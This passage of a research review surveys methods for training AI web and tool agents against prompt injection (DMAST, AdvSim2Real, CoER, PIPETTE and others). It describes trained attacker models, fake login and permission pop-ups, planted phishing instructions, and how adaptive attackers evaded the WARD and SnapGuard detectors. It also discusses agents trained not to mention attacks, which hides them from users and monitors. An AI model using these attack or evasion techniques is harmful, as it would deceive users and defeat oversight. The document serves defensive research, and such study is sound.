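| Gemma 3 12B agent | MiniWob++, attack success | MiniWob++, safe completions | VisualWebArena, attack success | VisualWebArena, safe completions |
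|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.9% | 14.0% | 41.2% | 6.2% |
| After imitation | 16.8% | 19.5% | 36.4% | 5.1% |
| After oracle stage | 15.3% | 23.3% | 36.7% | 8.2% |
| After self-play | 10.8% | 25.7% | 21.4% | 10.2% |
| After self-play, with security prompt | 4.5% | 25.0% | 7.2% | 8.2% |

Leaks on VisualWebArena fell from 41.2% to 21.4%. The drop is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real. Since the agent had trained only on MiniWob++, it must have learned something more general than the layout of those pages. Completions rose from 6.2% to 10.2%, a difference of about four tasks that could be chance. Both improvements are clear on MiniWob++, where there were many more attempts.

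Self-play accounts for 15 points of the 20-point drop in leaks on VisualWebArena and more than half of the smaller drop on MiniWob++. The first two stages mainly helped the agent complete MiniWob++ tasks.

The oracle stage may mostly have helped the agent early in training. After five iterations of self-play, the full method had a leak rate of 11.0% on MiniWob++, compared with 13.4% for a run without that stage. After ten, the leak rates were 10.8% with the stage and 11.2% without it, and the safe completion rates were 25.7% and 23.8%. Liu and colleagues see a lasting benefit here, but both of the final differences are within about one standard error.

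On VisualWebArena, the security prompt behind the suspected "refusal collapse" had a lower leak rate by itself (8.2%) than DMAST did. Adding the prompt to the DMAST-trained agent brought the rate to 7.2%, practically the same as with the prompt alone, but the trained agent completed about eight tasks instead of three. On MiniWob++, the combination did better than the prompt alone on both measures, with 4.5% leaks instead of 7.4% and 25.0% safe completions instead of 15.3%. A developer who can use both has good reason to, at least against an attacker that hasn't adapted to the prompt.

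Unlike ARLAS, DMAST doesn't include a task-only agent, so its results can't show how much of the improvement came from ordinary task practice. The nearest comparison is an agent trained by RL against automated red-teaming. Its leak rate was 14.6% on MiniWob++ and 30.9% on VisualWebArena, compared with 10.8% and 21.4% for DMAST. The difference on MiniWob++ is fairly convincing, but the one on VisualWebArena is only about 1.5 standard errors.

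Liu and colleagues also paired agents and attackers from different points in self-play. Against the attacker from before self-play, the agent's success rose from 19.6% to 31.2% over ten iterations, and leaks fell from 7.1% to 4.9%. The attacker had tripled its success rate by the fifth iteration, and by the tenth it was better at getting past trained agents than at exploiting the original agent. This makes it more plausible that specialisation also contributed to Qwen's odd result in ARLAS.

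### Reasoning that never mentions the attack

The oracle's instructions forbid any reference to attacks, pop-ups or suspicious elements. Even a sentence saying that the agent will ignore a security alert counts as bad reasoning. The oracle must restate the goal, identify the elements the task needs and choose the action, as though nothing else were on the page. Liu and colleagues explain why in the same instructions: "An agent that ONLY thinks about the task is immune to distractions."

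An agent that stops to analyse a fake dialog uses steps and attention on the attacker's text, and it may conclude that the text is genuine. In one recorded success, the attacker had covered a list with a demand for the user's password. The trained agent reasoned only about the names in the list and where to drag them, and it finished the task.

But "immune" is too strong, because the agent still has to decide which elements belong to the task. The agent that gave away an email address in the date example was thinking about its task the whole time, but it had accepted verification as part of that task. An instruction to focus on the goal helps little when the attacker has disguised the form as a step towards that goal.

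The agent's silence can also harm the user. If the agent doesn't mention a fake password box, the user doesn't learn that the site is compromised and may later type a password into the same box. A developer or monitoring program that reads the agent's reasoning will find no trace of the attack either. Liu and colleagues defend the rule only as a way to keep the agent on task, and they don't mention warnings in their list of limitations.

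*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) examined SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer the answer to its user's request over the answer to an injected one. In a test with malicious emails, models with and without this training both withheld what the attacker wanted, but the training suppressed reports of suspicious content. A score based on attack success would rate the two models as equal, although only the one without SecAlign tends to alert its user.

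The DMAST reward doesn't encourage warnings either, since a safe completion earns +1 with or without one. Self-play also penalises the model for drifting from its state after the oracle stage, which would tend to preserve its habit of not warning. The run without the oracle stage ended up with nearly the same scores, so the habit may not be necessary. A useful experiment would have the oracle mention the fake form in one sentence and then continue the task. If the leak rate were similar to that with a silent oracle, there would be little reason to train the agent to stay silent.

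### One threat on small pages

Both projects train only against leaks of private data. Liu and colleagues say that covering other threats would require just a new reward function, but each threat would also need its own reliable check.

Absolute performance is also low. After all three stages, the DMAST agent safely completed about one in ten of the VisualWebArena tasks that the researchers had chosen for being easy or of medium difficulty. They attribute the low completion rate mainly to the model's small size. Training attempts in both projects lasted at most five steps, so neither agent practised resisting attacks during a long task, where an attacker gets many more chances.

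The training tasks were also fixed in advance. Hashmi and colleagues point out that ARLAS, DMAST and CoER all adapt the attacks to the agent but leave the tasks unchanged. Tasks the agent has mastered therefore stop providing a training signal, and every new task needs a working website to run on.

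## Training inside a simulated web

Hashmi and colleagues address both limits in AdvSim2Real, released in October 2026. Their web agent trains on pages that a language model generates as the agent browses. One model can therefore write new tasks throughout training, and another can add false notices to the pages, without anyone building a website.

### Pages that a model predicts

The simulator is *WebWorld*, which Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained on 1.06 million recorded web sessions. It takes the pages and actions so far and generates the next page as an accessibility tree. For example, if the agent fills in a name and clicks "Submit", WebWorld generates what a site would plausibly show next. To add an injection, the attacker sends WebWorld a request along with the agent's action, and WebWorld includes a notice in the next page, written in that page's style. Hashmi and colleagues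 froze the weights of the 14-billion-parameter version, so every agent faced the same simulator.

In *DynaWeb*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained web agents by reinforcement learning on predicted pages, without an attacker. They give the usual reasons for simulating the web: practice on the live web is slow and expensive, and an agent might buy something or change an account by mistake.

WebWorld's predictions can be wrong. Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4o score how well each predicted page reflected the effect of the agent's action, and the 14-billion-parameter version scored about 71%, roughly level with Claude Opus 4.1. They also warn of "sycophancy", WebWorld's tendency to predict the outcome the agent was trying to achieve, so an agent that has filled in a form wrongly may still get a confirmation page.

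### Tasks at the edge of the agent's ability

AdvSim2Real trains a task writer, an attacker and an agent. All three start from the same small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and each learns its own set of additional weights. A larger frozen model, Qwen3.8-27B, judges whether each attempt completed the user's task.

The first stage contains no attacks. The task writer invents a goal and a starting page, and the agent attempts the task several times. If the judge accepts a share $p$ of the attempts, the task writer earns

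$$q(p) = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

If the agent attempts a task six times, the task writer receives a reward of 1 for three successes, about 0.33 for one or five, and 0 for none or six. A small penalty discourages near-copies of the same task. The agent then trains on new tasks from the updated writer. As the agent improves, the writer gets no reward for tasks the agent has mastered, so it has to produce harder ones. Tasks that the agent solves about half the time are also the least likely to give every attempt in a group the same reward.

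After three rounds, the researchers freeze the task writer and add the attacker for the second stage, which also lasts three rounds. In each round, the attacker first trains against the current agent. The agent then trains on a mixture with a target of half new attacks, a quarter attacks from earlier rounds and a quarter clean tasks. The attacker gets one injection per attempt.

### How the attacker earns credit

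A small agent fails many tasks without any help. An attacker that earned a reward for every failure would get credit for those too, and would have less reason to write effective notices. Hashmi and colleagues therefore reward it only for turning a success into a failure:

1. The agent attempts a task several times without an attack, and the program saves each run. The researchers use only tasks that the agent solves at least half the time in a first check.
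2. The attacker reads the user's goal and the first page. It then writes its request, a marker phrase that should appear on the page, and the step at which to show the notice.
3. The program returns each saved run to that step, with the same history and the same next action, and WebWorld predicts the next page with the notice included.
4. The agent continues from that page, and the judge assesses the whole run.
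5. The attacker earns credit if the judge accepted the original run but rejects the new one, and if the marker phrase or most of its longer words appear on the page.

The attacker's reward for a proposal is the share of successful clean runs that it managed to spoil:

$$R_A = \frac{\sum_i c_i\, b_i\, v_i}{\sum_i c_i} - \text{penalty for near-copies}$$

For run $i$, $c_i$ is 1 if the clean version succeeded, $b_i$ is 1 if the attacked version failed, and $v_i$ is 1 if the notice appeared. Here is an invented example with six runs.

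| Run | Without the notice | Notice appeared | With the notice | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | Yes | Failure | 1 |
| 2 | Success | Yes | Failure | 1 |
| 3 | Success | No | Failure | 0 |
| 4 | Success | Yes | Success | 0 |
| 5 | Failure | Yes | Failure | 0 |
| 6 | Failure | Yes | Failure | 0 |

The attacker gets credit for two of the four clean runs that succeeded, so it earns 0.5 before any penalty. If every failure counted, it would earn 5/6, or about 0.83, even though three of the five failures were unrelated to a visible notice.

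Chance still affects the outcome, because a repeated run can turn out differently without any attack. Hashmi and colleagues later compared 9,449 pairs of test attempts at the same task, one with an attacker and one without. Only the clean attempt succeeded in 29.1% of pairs, and only the attacked one in 5.5%. Chance alone should produce about as many of each, so it could explain a fifth, or somewhat more, of the cases where only the clean attempt succeeded. Chance probably matters less in training, where both versions of a run share every step before the notice.

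### Whether an attacked task is still solvable

A successful clean run shows that the agent could complete the original task, but the attacked version may be impossible. When WebWorld adds a notice to a page, it sometimes removes a control that the task needs. If the submit button disappears, every run will fail and the attacker will earn full credit.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, ran into the same problem with mazes. They trained an adversary to design mazes for an agent, the protagonist. When the adversary's reward was simply the protagonist's failure, it had every incentive to put the goal out of reach. Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent, the antagonist, which attempts the same maze. The adversary earns an estimate of the protagonist's regret, meaning how much better it could have done:

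$$\text{regret} = \text{antagonist's reward} - \text{protagonist's reward}$$

Both agents score zero in an impossible maze, and so does the adversary, which is rewarded only for mazes that one agent can solve and the other can't yet. On an unfamiliar labyrinth, protagonists trained this way succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for those trained against the simpler adversary and none for those trained on random mazes.

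*Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (Gur, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to websites. Its adversary assembled sites from 40 ready-made parts, such as text boxes, menus and product carousels. Twenty-six of them added something the agent had to fill in or select, and the rest were mostly clutter that could distract the agent but wasn't meant to deceive it. The original PAIRED failed to learn here, partly because the two agents scored so similarly early on that the adversary got almost no signal. Gur and colleagues counted whichever agent did better as the antagonist, and they pushed the adversary to build simpler sites while both agents were struggling. The resulting agents completed more than 80% of the easiest tasks on unfamiliar test sites.

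AdvSim2Real compares one agent with and without a notice, which helps to show that the notice caused the failure. PAIRED compares two agents in the same environment and so shows that success was possible. A developer could combine these comparisons by warning a second agent about the notice, having it attempt the attacked page, and crediting the attacker only if that agent succeeds.

### Results in the simulator

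Hashmi and colleagues tested their agents on 150 form-filling tasks, such as finding the cheapest item that meets several conditions or working out an invoice total. All the tasks come from ten templates, and 50 of the tasks are close variants of eight others. Each page has two fields the agent must leave alone and two buttons it must not press.

The test attackers are the three versions saved during the second stage and Kimi-K3, a leading model from the Chinese company Moonshot that was not used in training. During tests, the attacker watches each page and decides when to use its single injection. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the judge accepted, averaged over three runs (two for Kimi-K3).

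| Agent | No attack | Trained attackers | Gap | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.89% | 48.07% | 26.8 points | 23.00% |
| After the first stage | 79.33% | 54.34% | 25.0 points | – |
| After both stages | 81.33% | 57.48% | 23.9 points | 30.72% |
| Second stage only | 76.67% | 57.04% | 19.6 points | – |
| Untrained Qwen3.5-9B | 78.22% | 56.96% | 21.3 points | – |

Two-thirds of the improvement under attack came from the first stage, before the agent had seen any injections. After each of that stage's three rounds, success under attack was between 54% and 55.5%. Clean training improved success under attack at least as much as success without attacks, whereas in AnTrap most of the gain disappeared when a trap was present.

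The difference probably comes from what counts as a successful attack. The attacker here mainly tries to stop the task, so an agent that wastes a step but recovers and submits the form has defeated the attack. The untrained 9-billion-parameter model did about as well under attack as the fully trained smaller one, which supports this explanation. Hashmi and colleagues did not measure how often the agent did what the attacker wanted, so the results can't show whether it became harder to deceive.

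The second stage added 3.1 points under attack and 2.0 without one. Both gains are smaller than two standard errors, based on the spread between test runs. The gain under attack was 5.8 points against the oldest attacker, 2.5 against the next and 1.1 against the newest. No comparison agent continued training on clean tasks for three more rounds, so extra practice might have produced some of the improvement.

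A separate agent that skipped the first stage allows a rough comparison of adversarial and clean training. Three rounds of the second, adversarial stage took it to 57.0% under attack and 76.7% without an attack, while three rounds of clean training led to 54.3% and 79.3%. Adversarial training therefore seems to have slightly increased robustness and slightly reduced ordinary skill, though the researchers did not match the amount of computation. The agent that skipped the first stage also has the smallest gap in the table between the two scores, but the agent trained in both stages did slightly better under attack and clearly better without one.

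Planned difficulties made a larger difference in other simulated environments. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained agents to use software tools, with a model simulating the tools' responses. Ordinary simulated training raised an agent's score on MCPMark, a benchmark of tool use, from 21.5% to 24.6%. When the simulator also followed instructions to introduce errors, partial results and other difficulties, the score reached 33.8%. These difficulties are interruptions rather than attacks, and the instructions also gave the simulator more information about how each task should work, which probably explains part of the gain.

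### How much of an attack the agent saw

The scores against trained attackers include many attempts without an injection, because these attackers could wait for a better moment and sometimes waited until the attempt was over. They requested an injection in 66.5% to 81.0% of attempts, depending on the version. In those attempts alone, success under attack was 41.75% before training, 46.50% after the first stage and 49.45% after both. The gaps then barely narrow, from 33.1 points to 32.8 and 31.9. This comparison is also imperfect, because the attackers may have chosen to act on harder tasks.

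WebWorld often toned down or dropped attackers' requests that would look implausible on a real page. With the trained attackers, the exact marker phrase appeared in fewer than 0.5% of attempts. The agent may still have seen a reworded notice, as it did in the reset-button example, but it is hard to say how strong these attacks were.

Kimi-K3 requested an injection in at least 95% of attempts, and its marker phrase appeared in 72% to 81%. These high rates help explain why it did so much more damage, although it may also write more convincing notices. Training raised the agent's success rate against it by 7.7 points, a relative improvement of about a third. The gap narrowed only slightly, from 51.9 points to 50.6.

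Most of that improvement was already present after the first round of the second stage, when the agent scored 29.67%. Hashmi and colleagues did not test the agent from the end of the first stage against Kimi-K3, so clean training may account for much of the gain here too. Part of the gain probably came from the agent reaching the end of the task more often. Against Kimi-K3, the untrained agent used up its 12 actions without a final message in 28.3% of attempts, compared with 15.4% for the trained agent.

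### From the simulator to a browser

To test whether the skills carried over to a real browser, the researchers turned the same 150 starting pages into working web pages and ran the agents in Chromium. A program checked the submitted values, the protected fields and the forbidden buttons. The test included no attacks and covered only the untrained agent and the agents from the first stage.

| Agent | Judge, simulator | Judge, browser | Strict check, browser |
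|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.89% | 31.1% | 25.56% |
| After the first stage | 79.33% | 49.8% | 44.44% |

Training raised strict success by almost 19 points in a real browser, far more than the 4.4 points in the simulator. The agent mostly learned to complete the task, with the share of attempts that never submitted the form falling from 16.2% to 2.0%. In more than half of all attempts, the trained agent still submitted a form with at least one wrong value.

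In the table, the simulator also appears to cause more error than the judge. The same judge accepted 74.89% of the untrained agent's simulated attempts but only 31.1% of its browser attempts, and the strict check removed only another 5.5 points. WebWorld can display a value that the agent never entered, which is consistent with the sycophancy Xiao and colleagues describe. The browser also used a different page format and rejected malformed commands that WebWorld accepted, though few attempts failed for that reason alone.

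On tasks that asked for the cheapest option meeting every condition, the judge accepted 40% to 58% of simulated attempts, depending on the agent, but no attempt in the browser passed the strict check. Success rates under attack come from the same simulator, so they may be similarly inflated. The four agents tested in the browser ranked in the same order under the judge and the strict check, which makes comparisons between agents more trustworthy than the percentages. But nobody ran the agents from the second stage in the browser, so all the evidence that they resist injections comes from simulated pages.

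### Agents that read screenshots

The AdvSim2Real agent reads only text, and skills learned from text don't automatically carry over to screenshots. In *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels*, Xu and Wang (2026) trained an agent on text descriptions of simulated phone apps. It completed 87.5% of new versions of its practice tasks from text, but only 43.0% when a small vision model read the screenshots for it. The vision model tended to miss or misread the same items. Training it on about 2,000 screenshots, without changing the agent, raised success to 80.9%. Xu and Wang included no attacks, but a vision model that misses ordinary buttons could also miss the detail that distinguishes a fake button from a real one.

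Simulators can also produce images. In *WM-R1*, Han and Qian (2026) trained phone agents with a frozen model that writes each new screen as HTML, which a browser turns into a screenshot. Their 7-billion-parameter agent completed 39.8% of AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 22.4% for the untrained model. Part of the gain comes from the trained agent's ability to preview the result of an action in the simulator before taking it. With that kind of preview alone, the untrained model reached 28.7%. Han and Qian did not include an attacker, but the same setup could generate fake dialogs for an agent to train on.

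## Whether the training holds against attackers it did not include

CoER, which Zhang and colleagues released in September 2026, tests whether training carries over to unfamiliar attacks. It compares fixed attacks with a trained attacker on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. The agent reads only text, so the results apply to screen-reading agents by analogy.

### Fixed templates and a trained attacker

The test has 1,512 cases in seven settings, including banking, shopping and office work. Of these, 157 contain no attack, 168 use an injection that follows one of four published templates, and 1,187 use injections written by an attacker model. The attacker is given the user's task, the agent's visible actions and its own earlier attempts, so if the agent ignores one injection, the attacker can try a different one in the next tool response. Its weights stay frozen, so every agent faces the same attacker.

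| Qwen3.5-9B agent | Attack success, fixed | Attack success, adaptive | Safe completion, adaptive | Success without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 13.1% | 41.3% | 39.6% | 77.9% |
| PPO on fixed templates | 5.0% | 31.0% | 46.7% | 75.6% |
| GRPO on fixed templates | 6.2% | 39.8% | 36.9% | 78.8% |
| Co-training | 4.4% | 25.8% | 54.8% | 79.2% |
| Co-training, then SFT (CoER) | 0.4% | 0.2% | 76.2% | 80.5% |

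After training, the GRPO agent was almost as vulnerable to the trained attacker as before and safely completed slightly fewer tasks. Testing only on the templates would have missed this, because training more than halved the agent's susceptibility to them. The PPO agent did better, but its attack success rate fell by only 25% against the trained attacker, compared with 62% on the templates. Even the gain on the templates may be narrow, since the paper doesn't show that it extends to unfamiliar ones.

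The table is weak evidence on whether PPO is better than GRPO. The GRPO agent comes from step 50 of its training, where its reward peaked, while the PPO agent apparently comes from step 240. Each GRPO step also took seven to eight times as long as a PPO step.

The attacker's strength comes partly from adjusting during an attempt, but much of its advantage over the templates comes from what it had already learned to write. In a separate test with at most three injections per attempt, it succeeded against the untrained agent 38.8% of the time. Without any feedback, it still succeeded 29.6% of the time, more than twice the templates' rate.

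This attacker came from CoER's co-training, so the co-trained agents had already trained against related attackers, while the PPO and GRPO agents had not. It is therefore a reasonable test of whether fixed-template training generalises, but it favours the co-trained agents in the last two rows of the table. Practice against older attackers also made surprisingly little difference. An agent co-trained with only the latest attacker and some templates had an adaptive attack success rate of 28.1%, compared with 25.8% for the agent that also faced older attackers.

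### Imitation after co-training

Most of the final improvement came after the reinforcement learning had finished. Zhang and colleagues used attackers saved during co-training against two other models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, while those models worked through the training tasks. They kept only runs in which the model completed the task safely. There were 5,760 of these, and 4,907 included an attack. They then trained the co-trained agent to imitate these runs.

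Co-training first lowered the adaptive attack success rate by about 15 points, and imitation then lowered it by another 26. To separate the contributions, the researchers varied the agent's starting point and the attacks in the demonstrations. They kept the source tasks, teachers, number of demonstrations and amount of training the same.

| Agent before imitation | Attacks in the demonstrations | Attack success, one attempt | Safe completion | Attack success, any of eight attempts |
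|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Fixed templates | 15.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| Untrained | Co-trained attackers | 6.0% | 67.0% | 12.0% |
| Co-trained | Fixed templates | 9.0% | 65.0% | 15.0% |
| Co-trained | Co-trained attackers | 0.3% | 75.4% | 5.0% |

The co-trained starting point and the co-trained attackers each helped, and combining them worked best. The most surprising result is in the first row, where the agent had no reinforcement learning and its demonstrations contained only fixed attacks. The trained attacker still succeeded against it less often than against the co-trained agent before imitation (15.0% compared with 25.8%), and less than half as often as against the PPO agent, which had also practised on fixed templates. So fixed attacks can teach an agent a fairly general defence if it sees a good response to them, which a reward alone doesn't provide.

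The teachers' own resistance to attack probably matters a lot. GLM-5.2 supplied about four-fifths of the demonstrations, and the adaptive attacker succeeded against it only 0.4% of the time. CoER may have passed on robustness that GLM-5.2 already had. A developer whose model is already the most resistant one available would have no such teacher and might gain much less from CoER.

Imitation may also have made the agent less likely to warn users about attacks. In one recorded case, an email task contained a planted instruction to send out a phone number. The co-trained agent identified it as phishing and refused, while the agent after imitation carried on with the user's purchase. That response is safe, but the user gets no warning, as with DMAST's silent reasoning.

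### Attackers from outside the training

The final agent's 5.0% attack success rate over eight attempts shows that repeated attempts still help an attacker. The test was also fairly easy, because its four attackers came from the group that had helped produce the demonstrations.

Zhang and colleagues then froze the final agent and trained an attacker against it. The attacker's success rate never exceeded 0.59%, counting only attempts in which the agent reached an injection. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the attacker started with a success rate of 0.36%, or about one success in 280 attempts, which gave it very little to learn from. An attacker with a different starting point might find weaknesses that this one missed.

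The outside benchmarks give a better idea of how far the protection extends. The figures are attack success rates.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Co-trained | CoER |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 13.3% | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| AgentDyn, fixed attacks | 31.8% | 17.1% | 2.5% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 7.5% | 4.3% | 0.0% |
| InjecAgent, strengthened attacks | 22.7% | 17.4% | 2.0% |
| AgentLAB, attacks by GPT-5.4 | 37.4% | 15.8% | 14.1% |

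AgentLAB is the only one of these with an adaptive attacker from outside the Qwen family. GPT-5.4 wrote each attack and could revise it once if it failed, and the attack goals were of types the agent had not seen in training. Nearly all of the reduction in successful attacks came from co-training. Imitation, which had almost eliminated successful attacks in the main test, lowered the attack success rate here by only 1.7 points, about one standard error, though it raised safe completion from 70.4% to 77.1%.

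CoER's 0.2% failure rate is best read as applying to attackers closely related to the ones it trained with. It failed in about one in seven cases against GPT-5.4, and AdvSim2Real's agent also did worse against Kimi-K3, an attacker not used in its training.

The extra safety affected ordinary work unevenly. Across 157 tasks without attacks, CoER did as well overall as the untrained agent in the benchmark run. But it completed only 11 of the 16 banking tasks, while the untrained agent completed 15, and it made up the difference mainly on shopping and GitHub tasks.

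### Why trained attackers repeat themselves

Co-training can only prepare an agent for attacks that the attacker comes up with, and reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of those attacks. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained attackers and chatbots against each other with GRPO in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. The attacks are jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get harmful content out of the chatbot, so they are another analogy for injections. Their method, AdvGRPO, produced attackers that succeeded often but nearly always presented the harmful request as research for a thriller or crime novel.

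This happens because GRPO compares attempts within a group. Suppose one approach succeeds in 80% of attempts and another in 40%. Training will on balance make the second less likely, even if it exploits a weakness that the first doesn't. Once every attempt in a group succeeds with the familiar approach, the rewards are all the same and no longer push the attacker toward a different one.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways to keep the attacker's wording less predictable. The first, a bonus for unpredictability, made the attacks somewhat more varied but cut their success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. A larger bonus made the text incoherent. The second rebalances the training update to keep unpredictability steady, and it had little effect on variety or success rate. When the researchers read the attacks, they found the same trick in new settings, such as a documentary or a training course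 instead of a novel.

The chatbot trained against these attackers was much safer on some tests than on others. When it trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench and from 23.7% to 1.7% on WildGuardTest. On DAN, a collection of jailbreaks found in the wild, it fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. A chatbot trained with AdvGame, a different co-training method, reached 10.3% on DAN.

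Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the narrow attacks caused the weakness on DAN, but they didn't train a chatbot against more varied attacks to test this. They stopped training once the attacker's reward levelled off, because further training could fit the chatbot too closely to the attacker's few strategies. They suggest rewarding the attacker directly for new strategies, or adding jailbreaks from other sources.

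### Rewarding new strategies

In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the first of those ideas on injections against text-only tool agents. They began by comparing two existing methods for training attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. They used each method to attack an untrained agent on 560 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal, then trained the agent on the successful injections. They tested the trained agent on 40 pairs from another benchmark, using one fixed attack and two automated searches that try around 250 injections per pair. The last two columns show the highest of the three attack success rates.

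| Agent and source of training attacks | Training pairs compromised | Worst case after RL | Worst case after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 68.8% | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE | 70.5% | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL-Hammer | 25.2% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 27.3% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 41.1% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

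PISmith compromised twice as many training pairs as RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B, but RL on its attacks left the agent more vulnerable, with 19 of the 40 test pairs compromised, compared with 11 after RL on RL-Hammer's attacks. The other three comparisons between the two differ by only one or two pairs. Training against a more successful attacker therefore doesn't guarantee a better agent, though these results aren't enough to conclude that it produces a worse one.

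To test whether the attackers were reusing the same strategies, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They condensed the descriptions into a list of recurring strategies. Another model then scored, from 0 to 1, how fully the listed strategies explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20. PISmith's score stopped rising after the second of nine measurements, even though PISmith kept collecting injections.

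Both methods already encourage some variety, but what counts as variety depends on wording, so an attacker can meet the requirement by rephrasing an old trick or adding irrelevant text. The embedding distance that Wang and colleagues used to track ARLAS's attacks has a similar weakness, because changing names and topics can make two versions of one trick look far apart.

PIPETTE's attacker earns an additional reward for strategies that aren't on the list:

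$$r_{\text{new}} = s\,(1 - E)$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and $E$ is the share of the attack that known strategies explain. A successful attack earns an extra 0.1 when $E$ is 0.9 and an extra 0.8 when $E$ is 0.2. The program rebuilds the list regularly and keeps the old entries, so the attacker gains little by reusing an earlier trick. The score on unfamiliar attacks eventually reached about 0.60 for Qwen3-4B.

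PIPETTE's attacks produced the most robust agent in all four comparisons. The greater variety of these attacks is a plausible reason, but PIPETTE also collected more injections than the other methods, and nobody has checked the model's strategy scores against human judgement.

SFT gave lower attack success than RL in all six rows, which agrees with the CoER controls. This time SFT used no stronger teacher, and the agent learned to repeat on attacked inputs the actions it had taken on clean ones, much as in DMAST's oracle stage. But SFT also reduced ordinary performance more. Llama's success without attacks fell from 40.2% to between 15.5% and 29.9% after SFT, and to between 25.8% and 35.1% after RL. SFT's lower attack success may therefore be partly due to the agent becoming less capable overall.

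PIPETTE's own training procedure tries to avoid this loss. The agent first learns to check whether the latest tool output contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's task. DMAST's oracle, by contrast, had to leave any such check out of its reasoning. RL then adds a separate signal for each token, or piece of a word, that the agent produces after it encounters an injection:

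$$r(y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid \text{told to ignore the injection})}{P(y \mid \text{told to obey it})}$$

The signal is positive for a token $y$ that the agent would be more likely to produce when warned about the injection. The training program can calculate the signal because it has the injection's location. It adds a centred and capped version of the signal to the rollout's ordinary advantage, so tokens that lead towards the attack no longer get the same credit as tokens that advance the task.

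| Qwen3-4B agent | Attack success, fixed attack | Success under attack | Success without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| RL with one reward per rollout | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| With checks added | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| With checks and token signal | 1.4% | 58.1% | 64.9% |

Ordinary RL on the PIPETTE attacks provided nearly all the protection against this fixed attack, and the additions mainly helped the agent finish its work. The ordinary RL agent's worst-case rate was 20.0% once the automated searches were included, so the fixed attack made it look much safer than it was.

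The difference is even wider for SecOPD, a defence that other researchers trained into the larger Qwen3.6-27B. Five fixed attacks succeeded against it 0.5% of the time on average, while the stronger of the two searches compromised 30.0% of the test pairs. Repeated tries account for some of that difference, since the search needs only one success per pair. PIPETTE reduced the search's success rate on the same model from 70.0% to 5.0%, or two of the 40 test pairs, and on GPT-OSS-20B from 92.5% to 10.0%. The model writing the attacks had only 4 billion parameters, and a stronger attacker or a longer search might do better. PIPETTE trains its attacker only against the original agent, so it would miss any weakness specific to the hardened agent.

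### Fake notices with hidden destinations

For agents that read the screen, the closest test is the November 2026 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues at the University of Utah, a different team from CoER's. It places pop-ups on copies of ten websites, including security checks, sign-in requests and offers of a browser extension. Each pop-up leads to a harmful download, a fake login form or a request for permission, and this destination appears only in the page's code.

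The benchmark records how far each attack gets. Diversion means the agent reaches the attacker's page, and engagement means it clicks, types or otherwise interacts there. Compromise means it requests the file, types anything into the login form or grants the permission. Downloads start directly from the pop-up, so they count only towards compromise. A login compromise is closer to an attempted leak than a confirmed one, because the text need not be a real password.

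Separating the levels prevents a defence from getting credit for an agent's own hesitation or confusion. Without any defence, an agent given both screenshots and a list of page elements reached the attacker's page in every run but didn't interact with the page in 15.3% of them.

The Utah team tested eleven defences on an agent based on Qwen3-VL-8B, ten of which also worked with screenshots alone. None involved training the agent itself, so the results are not direct evidence about RL. The most relevant are WARD-0.8B and WARD-2B, two versions of a separate model that other researchers trained to detect injections, including some adaptive text attacks. If a detector raises an alarm, the run ends. For the adaptive test, a language model revised each pop-up for up to ten rounds, using feedback from the defence, and the team then ran the chosen version three more times. The table shows compromise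 rates for some of the defences.

| Defence | Fixed, with page elements | Fixed, screenshots only | Adaptive, with page elements | Adaptive, screenshots only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 92.0% | – | – |
| WARD-0.8B | 88.7% | 92.0% | 95.4% | 96.3% |
| WARD-2B | 87.0% | 91.5% | 92.0% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 24.3% | 80.6% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 60.9% | 74.1% | 88.3% |

Both WARD models had reduced compromise to zero on an older set of pop-ups that state the harmful task openly, but they barely reacted to the new ones, even before the attacker adapted. This is a harder form of the problem CoER found with fixed templates. The detectors had learned to recognise suspicious text, and the new pop-ups don't contain any. Some adaptive rates are higher than the rate with no defence because the attacker also revised pop-ups that had failed to persuade the agent.

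SnapGuard, which looks for visual and textual signs of an injection, seemed far better on the fixed pages. Nearly all its alarms came from a check of how visually plain the page was, which has little to do with deception. The attacker avoided that check by changing the page's appearance. DeAction checks whether each proposed action serves the user's task. It held up better when the agent had page elements, but in that setting it raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

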